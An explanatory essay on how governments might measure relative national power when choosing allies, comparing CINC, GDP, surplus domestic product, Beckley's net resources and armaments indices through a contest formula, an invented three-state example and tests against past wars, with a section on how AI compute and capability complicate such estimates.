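# Measuring relative power for alliance decisions when capability comes from AI

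## What an alliance decision needs to know about power

In international relations, relative power is one state's or coalition's capacity to prevail, compared with another's. Governments have to estimate it before they choose allies. Joining others against a strong state makes sense only if the group can hold that state in check, and a government that misjudges this may end up on the losing side of a war, or paying for an alliance it did not need. Scholars have mostly estimated power from figures such as population, steel production and the size of armies. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder, because part of what may soon make a state strong is in data centres and private laboratories, where outsiders struggle to measure it.

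### Balancing, bandwagoning and buck-passing

A government that faces a stronger or more threatening power can balance against it, which means offsetting its power by allying with others or by arming. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, calls the arming "internal balancing." The government can also bandwagon, which means siding with that power, or pass the buck, which means leaving others to check the threat.

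*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) gives two motives for buck-passing, or leaving other states to confront a shared threat. A state may want to save the expense, or it may expect to come out relatively stronger after the others have weakened each other. The 1930s are the usual example. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's occasion to take the lead, and some leaders in both countries hoped that Germany and Russia would wear each other down. Before 1914 the great powers had made the opposite mistake and followed reckless allies into war. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to mistaken beliefs about whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Leaders in 1914 thought attackers did, so losing an ally seemed likely and fatal. By the late 1930s leaders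 thought the advantage lay with defenders, and expected that an ally could hold out alone for a while.

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the standard statement of balance-of-power theory, argues that states normally balance against power. Given a free choice, they join the weaker of two coalitions, because it is the stronger one that can threaten them and because they care more about keeping their position than about improving it. Stephen Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) amends this, arguing that states balance against threat. In Walt's account, the threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power (roughly, its total resources), its proximity, its offensive capability and what others take its intentions to be.

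Early Cold War alliances fit Walt's theory better than Waltz's. In 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, by Walt's figures, and American naval and air forces were far superior. Yet most of the other industrial states allied with the United States. If they had been balancing against power alone, they would have sided with the Soviet Union. Their choice makes sense if they feared the Soviet Union more because it was nearer and seemed more aggressive. Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) drew the same conclusion from a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979.

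Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, points out that Waltz and Walt define balancing and bandwagoning differently. Waltz uses bandwagoning to mean joining the stronger coalition, while Walt uses it to mean aligning with the source of danger. A West European government that allied with the United States was therefore bandwagoning by Waltz's definition and balancing by Walt's.

Schweller also objects to Walt's evidence. Walt looked only at states under significant external threat, so he was unlikely to find the ones that join a winner for gain, as Italy did when it declared war on France in 1940. This seems right, so a government adding up the forces against it has to include unthreatened states that merely want a share of the spoils. But Schweller grants that Walt's theory holds up fairly well for threatened states, and a threatened state is the one making the alliance decision.

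So power is one of four inputs, and a government that estimates it perfectly can still misread the threat if it is wrong about intentions. But it still needs the estimate. According to Walt, balancing is most likely when the threatened state is strong enough to affect the balance, allies are available, and the outcome of the war is still in doubt. The first and third conditions are judgments about relative power.

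### Who is strongest, who could match them, and where the balance is heading

"How strong is that state?" runs together several questions that call for different kinds of measurement.

A government needs only a ranking to find out which state is strongest. Fairly crude figures are often enough if that state is far ahead of the next.

Judging whether a coalition could match the strongest state is harder, because it requires knowing the sizes of the gaps between states and adding up the members' strengths. Waltz wrote that lesser states are safer on the weaker side, "provided, of course, that the coalition they form achieves enough defensive or deterrent strength". Changes in membership can greatly alter a coalition's relative strength. Walt cites figures for the First World War in which Britain, France and Russia had 27.9% of world industrial production against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary,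 a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. After Russia left the war and the United States entered it, the share opposing the two central powers was 51.7%, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

An alliance decision also depends on how power is changing. Balance-of-power theorists look mainly at the level of power, whereas power transition theorists, as Williams explains in *The Balance of Power and War*, look at shifts in it and expect trouble when a dissatisfied challenger gains on the leading state. The two schools disagree about whether parity brings peace or war, but trends matter to a government choosing allies in either case. Suppose a coalition has a four-to-three advantage in resources, but its opponent's resources grow by 10% a year and its own by 4%. The advantage disappears in a little over five years. An alliance that looks sufficient when it is signed may therefore be too weak when its members need it,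 while a state whose partners are growing faster has a reason to wait. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book on responses to rising powers, accordingly considers the value of delay alongside the balance of forces.

### Resources or outcomes

The political scientist Robert Dahl held that one actor, A, has power over another, B, when A can make B do something B would not otherwise do. Taken literally, that means measuring power by outcomes, by seeing who gets their way. Williams notes that an observer would then have to know what B would have done if A had left it alone, which is almost impossible to establish between countries. Timing is probably a worse problem for an alliance decision. A government needs to know who is powerful now, but outcomes show who was powerful in the past, as Kitchen (2026) observes in *Methods of National Power Analysis*.

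Outcomes also depend on much besides power. Kitchen gives the example of the Vietnam War, in which the United States failed to achieve its goals, though few people would conclude that it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s. Michael Beckley, the political scientist behind one of the standard resource measures, chose resources over outcomes in *The Power of Nations* (2018) for much the same reason, and he also treats Vietnam as a war that the better-resourced side lost. A measure that ranked North Vietnam above the United States because of the war's result would have been a poor guide for any third country choosing between them.

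Anyone measuring resources risks mistaking them for power itself. Money and guns produce nothing until somebody uses them, and how much they produce depends on the opponent and the setting. Kitchen goes further and argues that it makes little or no sense to treat national power as a single quantity in the abstract. This is a serious objection to global rankings, but a weaker one to measuring power for an alliance decision, where the opponent and the possible partners are known and the kind of fight can at least be guessed at. Even there, more resources mean only better odds of prevailing.

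Latent power consists of resources that could be turned into military strength, such as people, industry and wealth. Existing power consists of the forces a state already has. A state can have much more of one than the other for years. Spending on arms does not measure either very well, since, as Kitchen notes, a year's budget leaves out weapons bought earlier, and corruption can raise the budget without adding capability. Which form of power matters more depends mostly on time, because a war that ends in weeks is fought with existing forces, while one that lasts years gives a state time to build forces from its latent power. The standard measures weight the two forms differently. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) averages a state's shares of the world's population, industry and armed forces, while Beckley's "net resources" are what a state has left after the costs of production,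 welfare and internal security.

### From resources to a chance of winning

If resources only improve the odds, a government would like to know by how much. Economists who study conflict use a simple formula for this, which Hirshleifer (1989) analysed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*:

p = S^m / (S^m + T^m)

Here S and T are the two sides' resources, and p is the chance that the side with S wins. One can also read p as that side's share of the prize. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, a term from Hirshleifer (2000), *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*. It sets how strongly an advantage in resources raises the chance of winning.

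A side with 57.1% of the combined resources outweighs its opponent four to three. At m = 1, its chance of winning is 4 / (4 + 3), or 57%, the same as its share of resources. At m = 3, its chance rises to 4³ / (4³ + 3³), or 70%. The table gives p for this ratio and two others.

| Ratio of S to T | S as a share of the total | p at m = 0.5 | p at m = 1 | p at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
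| 4 to 3 | 57.1% | 54% | 57% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 59% | 67% | 89% |

Only the ratio of the two sides' power affects their chances, so a government can work with shares and ignore the units. A high m also magnifies the effect of misjudging that ratio. If a coalition believes it has a four-to-three advantage and the true ratio is one to one, it overrates its chances by 7 percentage points at m = 1 and by 20 at m = 3.

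Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, interpret the exponent m as a measure of noise. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which resources have no effect, and as m grows without limit, the side with more resources always wins. The value of m for real wars is mostly unknown. Jia and Skaperdas found very little empirical work on the question, and the main data set on battles covers engagements that usually lasted a day at most, so it is weak evidence about whole wars. Hirshleifer chose the values 0.5, 1 and 3 as illustrations for his curves. A careful analyst will repeat the calculation at several values and check whether the decision changes.

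The formula also gives the value of a new ally, which depends on how strong the coalition already is. At m = 3, a coalition with 3 units against an opponent's 4 has a 30% chance of winning. One more unit adds 20 points, bringing it to 50%, and a second adds 16. At this m, returns to added resources increase until the coalition has about 79% of its opponent's resources, then diminish.

Hirshleifer himself criticized this form. It implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little the other commits, but real losers often keep something. He also thought that in war the steepest gains should come at parity, when a force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. His alternative makes p depend on the difference between S and T. The ratio form suits near-ideal conditions, with an open battlefield and full information, while the difference form suits wars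 with refuges, poor information and tired victors, which seem closer to the wars states actually fight. The ratio form is still the most commonly used, and because it doesn't depend on units, it is convenient when the data come as shares.

The formula also treats the two sides as interchangeable, although defenders usually have an advantage. Jia and Skaperdas describe a simple fix, which is to multiply each side's term by a constant weight. In the four-to-three case at m = 1, a defender with the smaller force needs a weight only 1.33 times the attacker's to make the contest even. At m = 3, it needs about 2.4 times. Christensen and Snyder found that beliefs about attack and defence shaped the alliances of 1914 and the 1930s. In this formula, those beliefs would be guesses about the defender's relative weight.

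### What AI adds to the estimate

Three quantities matter for a state's strength in AI. Compute is the computing capacity to train and run AI models, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Model capability is what an AI model can do, as shown by tests or use. Automated research is AI systems working to improve AI, for example by writing the code for the next model or running the experiments behind it.

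Compute, model capability and automated research could each add to a state's power, and each is hard to see from outside. Compute is the most like steel or population, because developers have for at least a decade turned more of it into better AI performance, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. But chips are small and states can buy them covertly; Anthropic, an American AI company with an interest in the matter, complains that Chinese laboratories evade export controls. Model capability is closer to what a government cares about, since a capable model might find weaknesses in an enemy's networks or help to design weapons. But the tests for it are imprecise, and Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it is mainly the companies building the models that understand their strengths and weaknesses, so even their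 own governments may be caught unprepared. Automated research affects how the balance changes over time, because a state with an early lead could use its AI to develop better AI faster and so widen the lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats this feedback loop as a danger to strategic stability. The research happens inside a laboratory, and outsiders may learn of it only when the next model appears.

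Rendall and colleagues write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting". They conclude that two governments assessing the same rivalry can disagree about who is ahead and go to war, each expecting to win.

How much any of this should add to S in the formula is an open question. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that national security now requires states to define, measure and forecast AI's effect on national power, and offers a qualitative model as a first step. Rendall and colleagues credit sceptics with the point that new technology must go through procurement and production before it changes what an army can do. Compute and model capability are therefore best counted as latent power until there is evidence that armed forces are using them. The answer may also differ from state to state. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs,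 argues that superior models and dominance in compute are key determinants of the struggle for hegemony between the United States and China, while other states can get strategically sufficient AI without building frontier models. If that is right, a middle power weighing an alliance should care more about the gap between the two leaders than about its own distance from them.

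## Calculating the standard measures

To put numbers into the contest formula, a government will usually start from one of several published measures of national power. These can rank different states as strongest when the states differ greatly in size and wealth.

This example calculates the standard measures for an invented world of three states. A is small and rich, B is populous and has most of the heavy industry, and C is between them in both population and income per person. The percentages in the table are shares of the three-state total.

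| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 300 million | 1,400 million | 500 million |
| GDP | $30 trillion | $24 trillion | $16 trillion |
| GDP per person | $100,000 | $17,143 | $32,000 |
| Military spending | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Military personnel | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| Energy consumption | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| Iron and steel production | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| Urban population | 18% | 60% | 22% |
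| Total population | 13.6% | 63.6% | 22.7% |

Two states can match the strongest one, for present purposes, if their combined score is at least as high as its own.

### CINC

Conflict researchers use CINC more than any other measure of power. Its data come from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars and the states that fight them. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and has two indicators each for population (total and urban), industry (energy consumption, and iron and steel production) and armed forces (spending and personnel).

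The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the calculation. For each year, the project adds up an indicator across all states and divides each state's figure by the total to get its share. It then averages the state's six shares, giving each the same weight. For B this comes to

(30 + 55 + 53 + 75 + 60 + 63.6) / 6 = 56.1%

The same calculation gives 23.1% for A and 20.8% for C. B is therefore the strongest state, and A and C together, at 43.9%, cannot match it.

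This result doesn't depend on any single indicator. B has more than half of the total on every indicator except military spending, and whichever indicator an analyst drops, B's average over the other five stays above 50%. Dropping two indicators, iron and steel and total population, narrowly reverses the result, with A and C together leading B by 50.5% to 49.5%.

Equal weighting means that a 1% share of the world's steel production adds as much to a state's score as a 1% share of the world's military spending. The calculation also treats a soldier or a tonne of steel as worth the same in every country, an assumption the Correlates of War Project itself calls sometimes questionable.

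When a figure is missing, the project averages the remaining shares. In the 2017 version, about 83% of the entries (each covering one state in one year) have all six indicators, and another 14% have five. This rule can inflate a secretive state's score. Suppose B published nothing about its military spending, its weakest indicator, and the project had no estimate of it. B's CINC would rise from 56.1% to 61.3%. The scores of A and C would also rise, because the total for military spending would no longer include B's, and the three scores would add up to 110%.

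A wrong figure can distort the results more than a missing one. Because of a typing error, version 3.0 of the data listed Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15.2 million instead of about 1 million, which raised Russia's CINC for that year from 0.05 to 0.11.

CINC leaves out geography, political institutions and the competence of officials. The project omitted location because it describes the relationship between two states rather than either state alone. It omitted institutions and competence because it considers them influences on how efficiently a state uses its capabilities, not capabilities themselves. These are sensible choices for a data set that has to cover every state. But a government making an alliance decision knows whom it might fight and where, so it can and should add location.

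The project also wanted indicators that had roughly the same meaning in every country and period since 1816, which limited its choices even for recent years. Compute cannot meet that requirement. A large data centre adds to a state's CINC mainly through the energy it uses, whether or not its computing is useful.

CINC is best suited to judging long wars between mass armies that depend on heavy industry for supplies, and to comparisons across many decades. Even these uses require care, because the minimum city size for the urban population figures rises from 100,000 people in 2001 to 300,000 in 2002. A state's score can therefore change between those years even if nothing in the state has changed. The data also end in 2022, so a government deciding in late 2026 has to update them itself.

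### GDP at market rates and at purchasing power

GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year. A has 42.9% of the three-state total, B has 34.3% and C has 22.9%. So A is now the strongest state, but B and C can match it together, since their combined GDP is $40 trillion and A's is $30 trillion.

Comparing GDP across countries requires converting it to a common currency, either at market exchange rates, which is simpler, or at purchasing power parity (PPP). PPP values every country's output at one set of prices, so that a haircut counts the same in Shanghai as in Chicago. The two methods differ most for poor countries, where low wages make haircuts and other services cheap. Exchange rates mostly reflect the prices of traded goods, so they understate what a poor country's money can buy at home.

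The choice between PPP and market exchange rates determines whether China or the United States has the larger economy. World Bank figures cited by CEPR, a think tank in Washington, put annual GDP at PPP at $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States, but the American economy is larger at market rates. CEPR considers PPP generally far more useful for comparing economic power. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, however, when Chinese companies compete for resources abroad, sellers in Nigeria or Canada do not care what the money would buy in Beijing.

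Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the better guide to how many soldiers a state can pay and how many weapons it can build at home. Market exchange rates are better for measuring what it can import, including AI chips, and how generously it can subsidise an ally. Most states do some of each, so an analyst may need both figures.

In the example, the choice between market rates and PPP could determine the result. Suppose the three states' GDP figures are at market rates. If B's prices are more than 20% below A's, B's GDP is larger than A's at PPP. If B's prices are half those of A and C, B's GDP at PPP is $48 trillion, more than A's and C's combined, and GDP leads to the same conclusion as CINC.

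GDP leaves out the weapons and wealth a state has already accumulated, and it includes a great deal that a government cannot easily turn to military use. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that in China, for example, Beijing can find it difficult to mobilise even state-owned firms. GDP figures are also estimates, though researchers usually treat them as exact, as Fariss, Anders and colleagues (2022) complain in *New Estimates of Over 500 Years of Historic GDP and Population Data*. Despite these limits, GDP is a reasonable first measure of latent power when states have similar incomes per person, but A, B and C do not.

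### Beckley's net resources

A country of a billion poor farmers may have a large GDP but little to spare, because the farmers consume most of what they grow. Beckley wants to count only what is left over. The costs he would need to subtract are hard to observe directly, so he approximates the surplus by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. GDP stands for the size of the economy, and GDP per person stands for how efficiently it turns people and materials into a surplus.

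| | GDP ($ trillion) | GDP per person ($) | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 76.5% |
| B | 24 | 17,143 | 411,429 | 10.5% |
| C | 16 | 32,000 | 512,000 | 13.0% |

A is again the strongest state, but B and C together have only 23.5% and cannot match it. C also overtakes B, although C's economy is a third smaller.

The product has no meaningful unit, so only the ratios matter. Writing the formula as GDP squared divided by population makes them easier to understand. Doubling a state's output with the same population quadruples its net resources, while doubling its population with the same output halves them.

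When two states have equal populations, the ratio of their net resources is the square of the ratio of their GDPs. In the contest formula, net resources at m = 1 therefore give the same odds as GDP at m = 2. An analyst who combines net resources with a high m may be counting one advantage twice.

The measure also depends on where borders run. If B and C merged, their joint GDP of $40 trillion and joint population of 1.9 billion would give a product of about 842,000, compared with about 923,000 for their separate scores added together. The merger would lower their measured net resources by nearly 9%, even if they lost no factories. The conclusion about A is the same either way, but the drop illustrates that the product is a rough proxy for a surplus that nobody has measured directly.

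Net resources are useful for judging a long rivalry, especially one in which each side must pay for expensive technology out of the surplus its people do not consume. They don't measure a state's current forces or how much of that surplus its government can tax.

Other analysts give Beckley's formula much less importance. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies it to forecasts of GDP at PPP for 2035 and scales the results from 0 to 100. This measure makes up 0.83% of the Australian think tank's index of power in Asia, so even a gap as wide as the one between A and B would add less than one point out of 100 to the difference in their overall scores.

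### Surplus Domestic Product

Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, start from the same complaint about GDP, but they subtract where Beckley multiplies. They divide national income into subsistence income, which covers the population's basic needs, and a surplus that the state could spend on arms or anything else:

Surplus Domestic Product (SDP) = GDP − (subsistence cost per person × population)

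The size of the deduction can be calculated from the published logarithms of US GDP, population and SDP in Miller's *add_sdp_gdp()*, a software function that attaches the estimates to other data. SDP was about half of American GDP in 1816 and about nine-tenths in 1920, which implies a subsistence cost of roughly $3 per person per day in 2011 dollars, or about $1,100 a year.

A deduction of that size hardly changes the balance among the three states. It takes about $0.3 trillion from A, $1.5 trillion from B and $0.5 trillion from C, leaving shares of 43.9%, 33.2% and 22.9%. A is still the strongest, and B and C together can still match it. They could do so even if subsistence cost three times as much.

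So SDP and net resources lead to different conclusions about whether an alliance against A is worth attempting, even though both are meant to measure a surplus. They differ because SDP deducts a fixed sum per person, which becomes trivial once a country is well above subsistence, leaving SDP close to GDP. In Beckley's formula for net resources, each further gain in income per person counts in full, however rich the country already is. If two states each have a GDP of $10 trillion, but one has 100 million people and the other 200 million, their SDPs are nearly the same, but the smaller state has twice the net resources.

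Which treatment is better depends on what the extra income represents. If a rich population expects pensions, hospitals and roads, much of the government's surplus may already be committed, and SDP does not subtract those commitments. If high income reflects skills and technology that also make better weapons, Beckley's formula is more accurate. SDP is most useful when some of the possible allies or opponents are poor, or when the comparison includes a period when nearly everyone was poor. For example, the deduction would remove half the GDP of a state that produces $2,200 per person.

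### Material Military Power

CINC includes soldiers and budgets but no weapons, and the measures based on GDP include no armed forces at all. Souva (2023), in *Material military power*, argues that the common measures lack surface validity because they focus on latent power and count major weapons only indirectly. Souva's alternative gives each country a yearly score from 1865 to 2019, based mainly on its armaments. It covers major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons, and ballistic missiles.

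Such a measure can differ sharply from one based on spending. The Modern War Institute's *How Do You Actually Measure Military Capability* uses a similar measure, the Military Equipment Index, which compares countries' weighted stocks of medium and heavy equipment. In 2015 Russia accounted for 4% of the world's military spending but 9.1% of its military capabilities by this index. Saudi Arabia accounted for over 5% of spending and about 1% of capabilities. Russia's share of capabilities was probably higher than its share of spending partly because it still had equipment bought decades earlier, and because a dollar at market rates buys more from a Russian arms factory than from an American one.

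An index of this kind needs weights because a submarine and a tank are not interchangeable, and choosing those weights takes judgment. It also includes little or nothing about crew training or the capacity to replace lost equipment. Souva's series also ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it omits the equipment losses that followed.

Weapons are nevertheless the right thing to count when war could come within months. A government that fears a sudden attack needs to know whether a potential ally has usable forces now, and GDP is a poor measure of that. The example includes no arsenals, so this method can't be applied to it. The Russian and Saudi figures show that military spending is an unreliable guide to weapons, so A's 50% share of spending is weak evidence that A would come out ahead.

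### Why the verdicts disagree

The table compares the results. The last column applies the contest formula at m = 3 to the two weaker states fighting together against the strongest.

| Measure | A | B | C | Strongest | Other two combined | Their chance at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 23.1% | 56.1% | 20.8% | B | 43.9% | 32% |
| GDP | 42.9% | 34.3% | 22.9% | A | 57.1% | 70% |
| SDP | 43.9% | 33.2% | 22.9% | A | 56.1% | 68% |
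| Net resources | 76.5% | 10.5% | 13.0% | A | 23.5% | 3% |

The measures disagree mostly because they treat population differently. A larger population raises a state's CINC score, since total and urban population make up a third of the index and a populous state will usually have more soldiers, who also count. GDP has no population term, so people count only through what they produce. Beckley's formula divides by population, so people who produce less than half the national average reduce a state's score.

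Suppose B gained 100 million people who produced nothing, with everything else unchanged. B would become stronger by CINC, which would rise from 56.1% to 56.4%, and weaker by net resources, where its share would fall from 10.5% to 9.9%. Its share of GDP would stay the same.

Iron and steel also matter because B's 75% share is its highest on any indicator, and the other formulas have no equivalent term. A tonne of steel enters GDP only at its price, which is low compared with the value of the software or aircraft engines that A might produce instead.

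Williams notes in *The Balance of Power and War* that the various measures correlate strongly, so a researcher's choice among them is unlikely to make a massive difference. This is plausible for a data set of nearly 200 states, most of them far weaker than the leaders by any measure, but the choice matters to a government comparing the top three. If C wanted to balance against the strongest state and used CINC, it would join A against B, and the coalition would still be too weak. If it used GDP, it would join B against A, with good odds. By net resources, A is also the strongest, but an alliance with B would be almost hopeless.

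Giving GDP per person a small weight is also enough to change the GDP verdict to the net-resources verdict. Beckley's formula gives GDP per person an exponent of 1, and using GDP alone is equivalent to an exponent of 0. B and C can no longer match A once the exponent reaches about 0.2. An analyst who thinks GDP per person matters, but much less than Beckley assumes, could therefore still conclude that C has no adequate coalition against A.

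## Checking the measures against past wars and disputes

The standard measures lead C to conflicting conclusions about whom to join, so C needs a reason to trust one more than another. An analyst can test each measure on past conflicts by scoring both sides and counting how often the side with the higher score won. The standard measures mostly do better than the 50% expected from chance, though by less than their wide use might suggest, and scholars disagree about which does best.

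### How often the stronger side won

Beckley ran one such test in *The Power of Nations*. It covers 54 wars, each between two states, and 276 disputes between 1816 and 2010. A dispute is a case in which one state threatened or used force against another.

| Measure | Wars won by the side with the higher score | Disputes won by the side with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
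| Net resources | 78% | 70% |

Net resources came first in both columns, but its lead over CINC among the 54 wars is only about four wars (42 correct, or 78%, against 38, or 70%). The comparison between them depends only on wars in which the two measures favour different sides. If there were just four such wars, net resources was right about all four, and random guessing would do as well one time in 16. If there were ten, net resources was right about seven, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

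The disputes are somewhat better evidence, since six percentage points of 276 disputes is about 17. But the same pairs of rivals appear in the records repeatedly, and a tenth dispute between two neighbours adds less information than a first dispute between two other states.

Beckley also reran 24 published studies that include a measure of power, to see which measure fitted their data best. Net resources fitted better than CINC in 17 of them but better than GDP in only 11. The case for preferring net resources is therefore fair against CINC but weak against GDP. That weakness is a problem for C, because whether an alliance with B is worth attempting depends on whether net resources or GDP is the right measure.

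The measures rank in a different order in Souva's test. The side with the stronger armaments won about 80% of the time, the side with the larger military budget about 75%, and the side with more net resources 69%. Beckley's figures for net resources were 78% for wars and 70% for disputes, so the mix of conflicts in each sample could explain much of the gap between Souva's 69% and Beckley's 78%. Chance could explain some of it too, because nine percentage points in a sample of 54 would be only about five wars.

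Souva's series also starts in 1865, half a century after Beckley's, and the stronger side seems to have won more reliably in the nineteenth century. Lindley and Schildkraut's *Is War Rational?* covers 79 wars between 1815 and 1991. States that started a war with at least three times their opponent's CINC score won around 80% of the time up to 1900 and 45% of the time afterwards. A sample with fewer early wars would therefore make CINC, and probably the other measures, look worse. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Arms* that military spending now follows economic surplus more closely than at any time in the past 200 years, so economic and military measures should disagree less about recent conflicts than about old ones.

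Researchers also disagree about who won. Lindley and Schildkraut compared the outcomes of the same 79 wars in two standard databases. In one, the state that started the war won 48 times, or 61%. In the other, it won 39 times, or 49%, mainly because the compilers were more cautious about declaring a winner. This 12-point gap is wider than the gap between the best and worst measures when tested on Beckley's wars. The databases also differ on who started the wars. One lists Poland as the initiator of the Second World War because its rule is to name whichever state took the first militarised action.

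Armaments and military budgets have another advantage in a test like Souva's, because states that expect a war usually arm for it and their scores already reflect those preparations. This is little help to a government choosing an ally for the next twenty years, because nobody has yet bought the weapons that will matter then.

Beckley and Souva each devised the measure that performed best in their own test. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but a comparison by someone who devised none of the measures would be stronger evidence.

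### A better forecast from the same data

Carroll and Kenkel (2019) also proposed a measure, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*. They report that the ratio of two states' CINC scores is barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes end, which is the most damaging result for any of the standard measures.

This seems to conflict with Beckley's 64%, probably because the tasks were different. Counting how often the stronger side won requires a winner, and most militarised disputes end without a clear one. A forecaster who must also predict stalemates has more ways to be wrong, and knowing which side is stronger may not help much in telling a stalemate from a victory.

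Carroll and Kenkel then applied machine learning to the data behind the CINC ratio, using a program to find a way of combining the inputs that matched known outcomes. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score was about ten times better than the ratio at predicting disputes, so the six indicators contain far more information than equal weighting captures. For example, steel might matter a lot in one period and very little in another, and an average with fixed weights cannot reflect that.

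Carroll and Kenkel reran 18 analyses by other researchers that use power as a background variable. Replacing CINC with their new score usually improved the fit, both on the data used to build each model and on data held back to check it. They also replicated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues of how the chance of conflict depends on power and on who benefits from the existing order. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had most of the power, contrary to the original conclusion.

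The training that makes the score this accurate also keeps it from explaining the outcomes it predicts. The program was trained on who won, so saying that a state won because its score was high would be circular. A government that only wants a forecast may not need an explanation, but without one it would struggle to judge whether the forecast still holds for a war unlike those in the data. Each score also describes a pair of states, so C could not get a figure for its coalition by adding its own score to B's.

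### What the record implies about decisiveness

Past wars give a rough idea of m, the decisiveness term in the contest formula. Lindley and Schildkraut found 25 wars in which a single state attacked a single opponent with at least three times the opponent's CINC score. The attacker won 76% of them. The formula gives an attacker with exactly a three-to-one advantage a 75% chance of winning at m = 1 and 96% at m = 3. Since some of these attackers had a larger advantage, the record fits an m of about 1 or less.

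Draws complicate the estimate because the formula doesn't account for them. As a check, ignoring the draws in a slightly larger group of 30 wars that no other state joined after the first day gives an m of at most 1.1 with one database's outcomes and 1.6 with the other's, still well below 3.

Some of this apparent randomness must come from CINC, since errors in measuring power make outcomes look more like luck than they are. A government with nothing better than CINC faces the same errors, so it should use the lower m. In the example, A and C together would have a 44% chance against B at m = 1, instead of 32% at m = 3. The value of m could differ for other measures, and an analyst would have to estimate it from each measure's own record.

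### Cases in which the measures failed

Averages over many conflicts can hide large errors about particular states, and an alliance decision is always about particular states.

In 1977, fourteen years before the Soviet Union dissolved, the former CIA official Ray Cline published an index that rated it twice as strong as the United States. Cline added up population, territory, economic capacity and military capacity, then multiplied the total by a score for national strategy and will. He set that score by his own judgment, and doubling it doubled a country's power rating.

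Beckley's measure errs, if anything, in the other direction. His 2018 book, *Unrivaled*, used it to argue that the United States would remain the only superpower for decades. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of scholarly reviews, Joshua Shifrinson objects that Soviet GDP was never more than 40% of America's, yet the Soviet Union competed as a superpower throughout the Cold War. Because the two populations were similar in size, Soviet net resources were at most 16% of the American figure (40% squared). Beckley can fairly reply that the side with more net resources did win in the end. But a West European government in the 1970s had Soviet divisions a few hundred kilometres away, and it would have been reckless to assume that the Soviet Union had only a sixth of America's power. Shifrinson suspects that a state can compete with the leader once its resources pass some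 threshold, and he criticizes Beckley for not identifying it.

In the same H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Emma Ashford concedes that Beckley's formula seems to be a better rough guide than GDP or CINC, but objects that it leaves out several things Beckley himself considers important, including security costs, investment flows and human capital. The book's more detailed comparisons do count costs, but unevenly. They include domestic security in China's military spending but leave out America's National Guard at home and a separate fund for its wars abroad. They treat natural resources as a strength for the United States but, because of dependence on oil and gas, as a weakness for Russia. Each choice is defensible by itself, as Ashford says, but together they are inconsistent, and both examples favour the United States.

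A different problem is that net resources can overrate small, rich states. By this measure, Kuwait was stronger than Iraq in 1990, when Iraq's army overran it within two days. Kuwait had few people and a great deal of oil, and the formula gives a high score for income per person without accounting for whether a country has enough people to defend it. Counting soldiers or tanks would have correctly ranked Iraq as stronger.

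CINC has the opposite bias. It has ranked China first since the 1990s, when the United States was far ahead in wealth and modern forces. The reasons are the same as for B in the example.

Such differences affect research on power transitions because they change when one state appears to overtake another. Carsten Rauch's *Challenging the Power Consensus* (2017) showed that GDP and CINC, which scholars had often treated as interchangeable, do not identify the same transitions. By CINC, China overtook the United States in the 1990s. By GDP at purchasing power parity, it did so in 2014, according to the International Monetary Fund figures that Christopher Layne cites in his introduction to the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. By GDP at market exchange rates, China has not yet overtaken the United States. By net resources, the United States is still more than twice as strong, even when the measure is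 calculated with GDP at purchasing power parity. A theorist who expects war around the time of an overtaking would therefore look for it in different decades depending on the measure.

The rivalry between Germany and Russia from 1891 to 1917 is one of Beckley's best cases. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the two economies were within about 5% of each other in size in both 1900 and 1913, but that German GDP per person was roughly two and a half times Russia's. Because GDP was nearly equal, the ratio of net resources is close to the ratio of GDP per person, which gives Germany an advantage of about 2.5 to 1. Germany defeated Russia while also fighting France and Britain in the west, although many contemporaries had feared Russia's size.

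Germany's defeat of Russia is imperfect evidence for Beckley's measure, because Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire also tied down Russian troops, and Russia left the war after two revolutions at home. Beckley could answer that poverty contributed to both revolutions, and that his measure should reflect this kind of weakness. A potential ally would also care that Germany, after beating Russia, lost the war to a coalition.

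### Errors in the figures

A typing error in one of 72,000 entries roughly doubled Russia's CINC score for 2000. The Correlates of War Project had compared the version of the data containing the error with the previous version and found a correlation of 0.99. The correlation across all states can therefore be nearly perfect even when the data are badly wrong about one great power. A government interested in Russia should check the six figures behind Russia's score itself. It could have caught this error by asking whether an army of 15 million was plausible.

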